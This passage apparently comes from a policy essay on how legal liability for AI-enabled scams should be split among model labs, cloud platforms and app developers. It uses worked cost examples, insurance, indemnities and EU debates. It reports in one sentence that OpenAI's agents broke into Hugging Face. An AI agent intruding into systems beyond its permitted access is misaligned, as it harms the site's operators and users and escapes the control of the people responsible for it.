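| Half each, regardless of fault | Neither | $100 | Both companies |
| Joint liability, with equal contribution regardless of fault | Neither | $100 | Both companies, or whichever can pay |
| Full loss on each | Both | $80 | Both companies |
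| Negligence for each | Both | $80 | Victims |
| Safe harbour for each, with strict liability outside it | Both | $80 | Victims |

If the lab is liable for everything, it buys the $30 classifier because doing so saves it $40. The platform owes nothing, so it does nothing to prevent misuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law to make the general point that a company that faces no liability will under-invest in prevention.

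Splitting the loss equally has a worse result, though it sounds fairer. The lab's $30 measure still saves $40, but half of that goes to the platform, so the lab would spend $30 to save itself $20. The platform faces the same choice, so neither acts. A company would have to bear more than 75% of the loss for its measure to be worth buying, and two companies can't both bear that much if their payments add up to the loss.

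The law could make each company pay the full $1,000, with one payment going to the victim and the other to the state as a fine. Both companies would then take their $30 measures, but each would expect to pay another $20, and this extra cost would make them turn away more honest customers.

Under a negligence rule, a company that spent the $30 owes nothing. If only one company is careless, it expects to pay $60, because there is a 6% chance of a loss and it must cover the whole loss. If both are careless and share the damages, each expects to pay $50. Spending $30 is cheaper in either case, so both companies do it without having to trust each other. A safe harbour has the same effect if its conditions require the same two measures.

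Joint liability lets the victim collect all the damages from one company, which can then recover a contribution from the other. If the companies contribute equally regardless of fault, neither has a reason to prevent misuse. If they contribute according to fault, a careful company can recover the whole payment from a careless one. That gives both a reason to prevent misuse, but only if the company at fault can afford to repay.

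The equal split works better when prevention is cheap. If each measure cost $15, a company would spend that to save $20. The problem is measures that cost more than half of what they save, which may well include human review.

Under a negligence rule, victims also bear the losses that careful companies fail to prevent, which in the example are an expected $20. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests supplementing fault-based liability with pooled funds modeled on the US vaccine injury fund. That fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. If the companies in the example paid a $20 levy, a fund could compensate those victims, and a careless company would still owe damages of its own.

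### Proving whose failure mattered

A negligence rule gives companies the right incentives only if victims can prove their cases. If victims could prove the platform's carelessness only 40% of the time, a platform that was the only careless company would expect to pay $24 instead of $60, so it would save money by skipping the $30 measure.

A claimant can fail to prove causation even when both companies admit they were careless. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If only the platform was careless, its carelessness raised the chance of a loss from 2% to 6%. Taking care would have prevented four of every six losses, so the platform loses the case.

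If both companies were careless, the chance of a loss was 10%, and either company's measure alone would have prevented only four losses in ten. Each can truthfully tell the court that its own care probably wouldn't have prevented the loss, although care by both would have prevented eight in ten. A court that applied the test strictly would hold neither liable. The lab then has no reason to spend $30 while the platform remains careless, and the platform has no reason to take care while the lab doesn't.

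Stored prompts could resolve this, because an expert could run the scammer's requests through the classifier the lab failed to use and see whether it would have blocked them. With such evidence, victims could tie four losses in ten to each company. Each company would then expect to pay $40, more than the $30 cost of the measure. Zero data retention removes this evidence, so it may shield a careless supplier from a lawsuit as well as protecting the customer's privacy.

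Without records, the law could shift the burden of proof. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes borrowing from the American rules on cleaning up polluted sites, which it says make each contributor liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. If two careless companies each paid half, each would expect to pay $50 and would again prefer to spend $30. But a company that played a trivial part in the harm could pay too much because it can't prove how small its part was. That risk would be smaller if companies could clear themselves by proving that they took the required measures, since it is easier for a company to document what it did than to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

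### When the app developer can't pay

An app developer may be able to prevent a loss more cheaply than the lab or cloud provider, but have almost no money to pay for the loss if it happens. Suppose a $10 check by the developer would cut the chance of a $1,000 loss from 10% to 6%. The check would prevent $40 of expected harm, so the developer should run it.

A developer with $150 can't lose more than $150. Under strict liability, the check lowers its expected payment from $15 to $9, a saving of $6. That is less than the check costs, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, running the check removes its liability altogether and saves $15, so the developer runs it. Negligence therefore gives somewhat poorer companies a reason to run the check. A developer needs more than $100 for the check to be worthwhile under negligence, compared with more than $250 under strict liability.

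Neither rule works if the developer has only $80. Running the check would save it at most $8, and a victim who sued would still be $920 short. Joint liability could cover that shortfall if the lab or platform was also at fault. Those companies would then have a reason to make the check a condition of access, but also to refuse small developers altogether, including many who would never cause harm.

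Insurance is another possibility. An insurer covering the full loss would have to charge about $100 without the check and $60 with it, ignoring its own costs. The $40 discount would more than cover the $10 check, but the insurer can offer it only if it can tell whether the developer is running the check. If it can't, every developer pays the same price and can save $10 by skipping the check. A lab could help by telling the insurer whether a developer sends user identifiers and how it has responded to warnings.

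The developer with $80 wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, so the law or the lab's contract would have to require it. Even with the check in place, the insurance would cost $60 and save the developer an expected loss of only $4.80, because most of the insurance protects other people. If it were required, any app that earned less than $70, the combined price of the insurance and the check, would close, even if it did a lot of good for other people.

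Requiring insurance only for riskier apps would spare many small developers from having to buy it. An app that summarises recipes can do much less damage than one that emails strangers, and a lab can usually tell them apart by asking a few questions.

### Contracts that move the loss again

Companies can partly change the legal split of liability through their contracts, and sometimes this helps. If the law put the whole loss on the lab, the lab could pay the platform $35 to carry out its $30 measure. The lab would save $40 for its $35, the platform would make $5, and the expected total would fall from $90 to $80. But the lab would need some way to verify the work, such as planted tests, or it might pay $35 for nothing.

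Indemnities can have the opposite effect. Under negligence, a lab that skips its $30 classifier while the platform is careful expects to pay $60. If a wealthy customer must reimburse that payment, the lab can skip the classifier at no cost to itself. If the customer is the developer with $80, the lab recovers little and still has good reason to be careful. The indemnity therefore weakens the lab's incentive most when the customer is a large company that can pay.

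Anthropic's terms partly guard against this, because the customer doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law. A court would have to decide whether careless monitoring counts. AWS's general indemnity has no similar exception for AWS's own fault, although it applies only as far as the law permits.

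A legislature could let companies recover losses caused by a customer's failures but not losses caused by their own. A developer that ignored three warnings about a user, for instance, could still owe the lab an indemnity, but the lab would have to bear its part of the loss if its own classifier had been switched off by mistake. The EU's less restrictive product liability rules stop a company from using a contract to avoid liability to the victim, but leave companies largely free to divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

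### The case for making the lab pay

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, and Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, both want AI companies to answer for harm from their models as other manufacturers do for their products. In a debate in October 2026, van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

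The best argument for holding labs liable is that a lab can fix a weakness once for everyone. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks, such as a model producing prohibited content, are easier to control in the model than by asking every developer to build overlapping safeguards. Labs also have more money than most developers and are easier for victims to find than an anonymous app company.

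Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a narrower version that would make companies liable if their models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer. In a case like that, there may be no human wrongdoer or careless developer to share the blame, so the proposal is less useful for deciding who should pay for a scam.

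Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act doesn't address the victims' complaint, because it wasn't designed to compensate them. A more serious objection is that liability wouldn't give labs the information they lack. Anthropic can't see the text of requests on Bedrock. Making it pay for every loss there would push it to demand that text, which banks and hospitals have already strongly opposed, or to stop selling through platforms.

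The lab may also have had little to do with the failure. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would reduce the lab's liability and increase the developer's if the developer had removed the safeguards. A rule that held the lab liable regardless would reward that developer for its carelessness. It would also have little effect on a foreign company that publishes a downloadable model, and that company could take business from the labs that American and European courts can make pay.

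### The case for making the intermediary pay

Lichtman and Posner made the classic case for intermediary liability when they argued that internet providers should be liable for viruses their subscribers spread. Their reasons apply quite well to cloud platforms. AWS reads requests automatically, reviews some flags and can suspend an account the same day. If it had to pay for misuse it should have stopped, it would have a reason to hire enough reviewers, even though suspending an account costs it money.

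App developers have a different advantage because they know what the product is for. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar point about users, who best understand how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain. For example, a toymaker knows that its product is for children, while the lab may know only that an account sends many short messages.

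But knowing how a model is used doesn't help an app developer repair it. FoloToy could add filters to its bear, but it couldn't retrain the OpenAI model the bear used. A cloud platform facing heavy liability might suspend a whole app over one user's misuse, since it often can't tell the app's users apart. Hamdani's warning that intermediaries may refuse worthwhile customers applies strongly here, especially if the platform also sells a competing model.

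Under a negligence rule, a court wouldn't have to choose between these positions, because it could judge each company on what it knew and could have done. FoloToy could be liable for selling its toy bear with inadequate filters. OpenAI could be liable too if it never asked whether the product was for children, or if it ignored signs in the traffic that it was. Holding both liable would give OpenAI a legal reason to ask the next toymaker about its product and give that toymaker more reason to test its filters.
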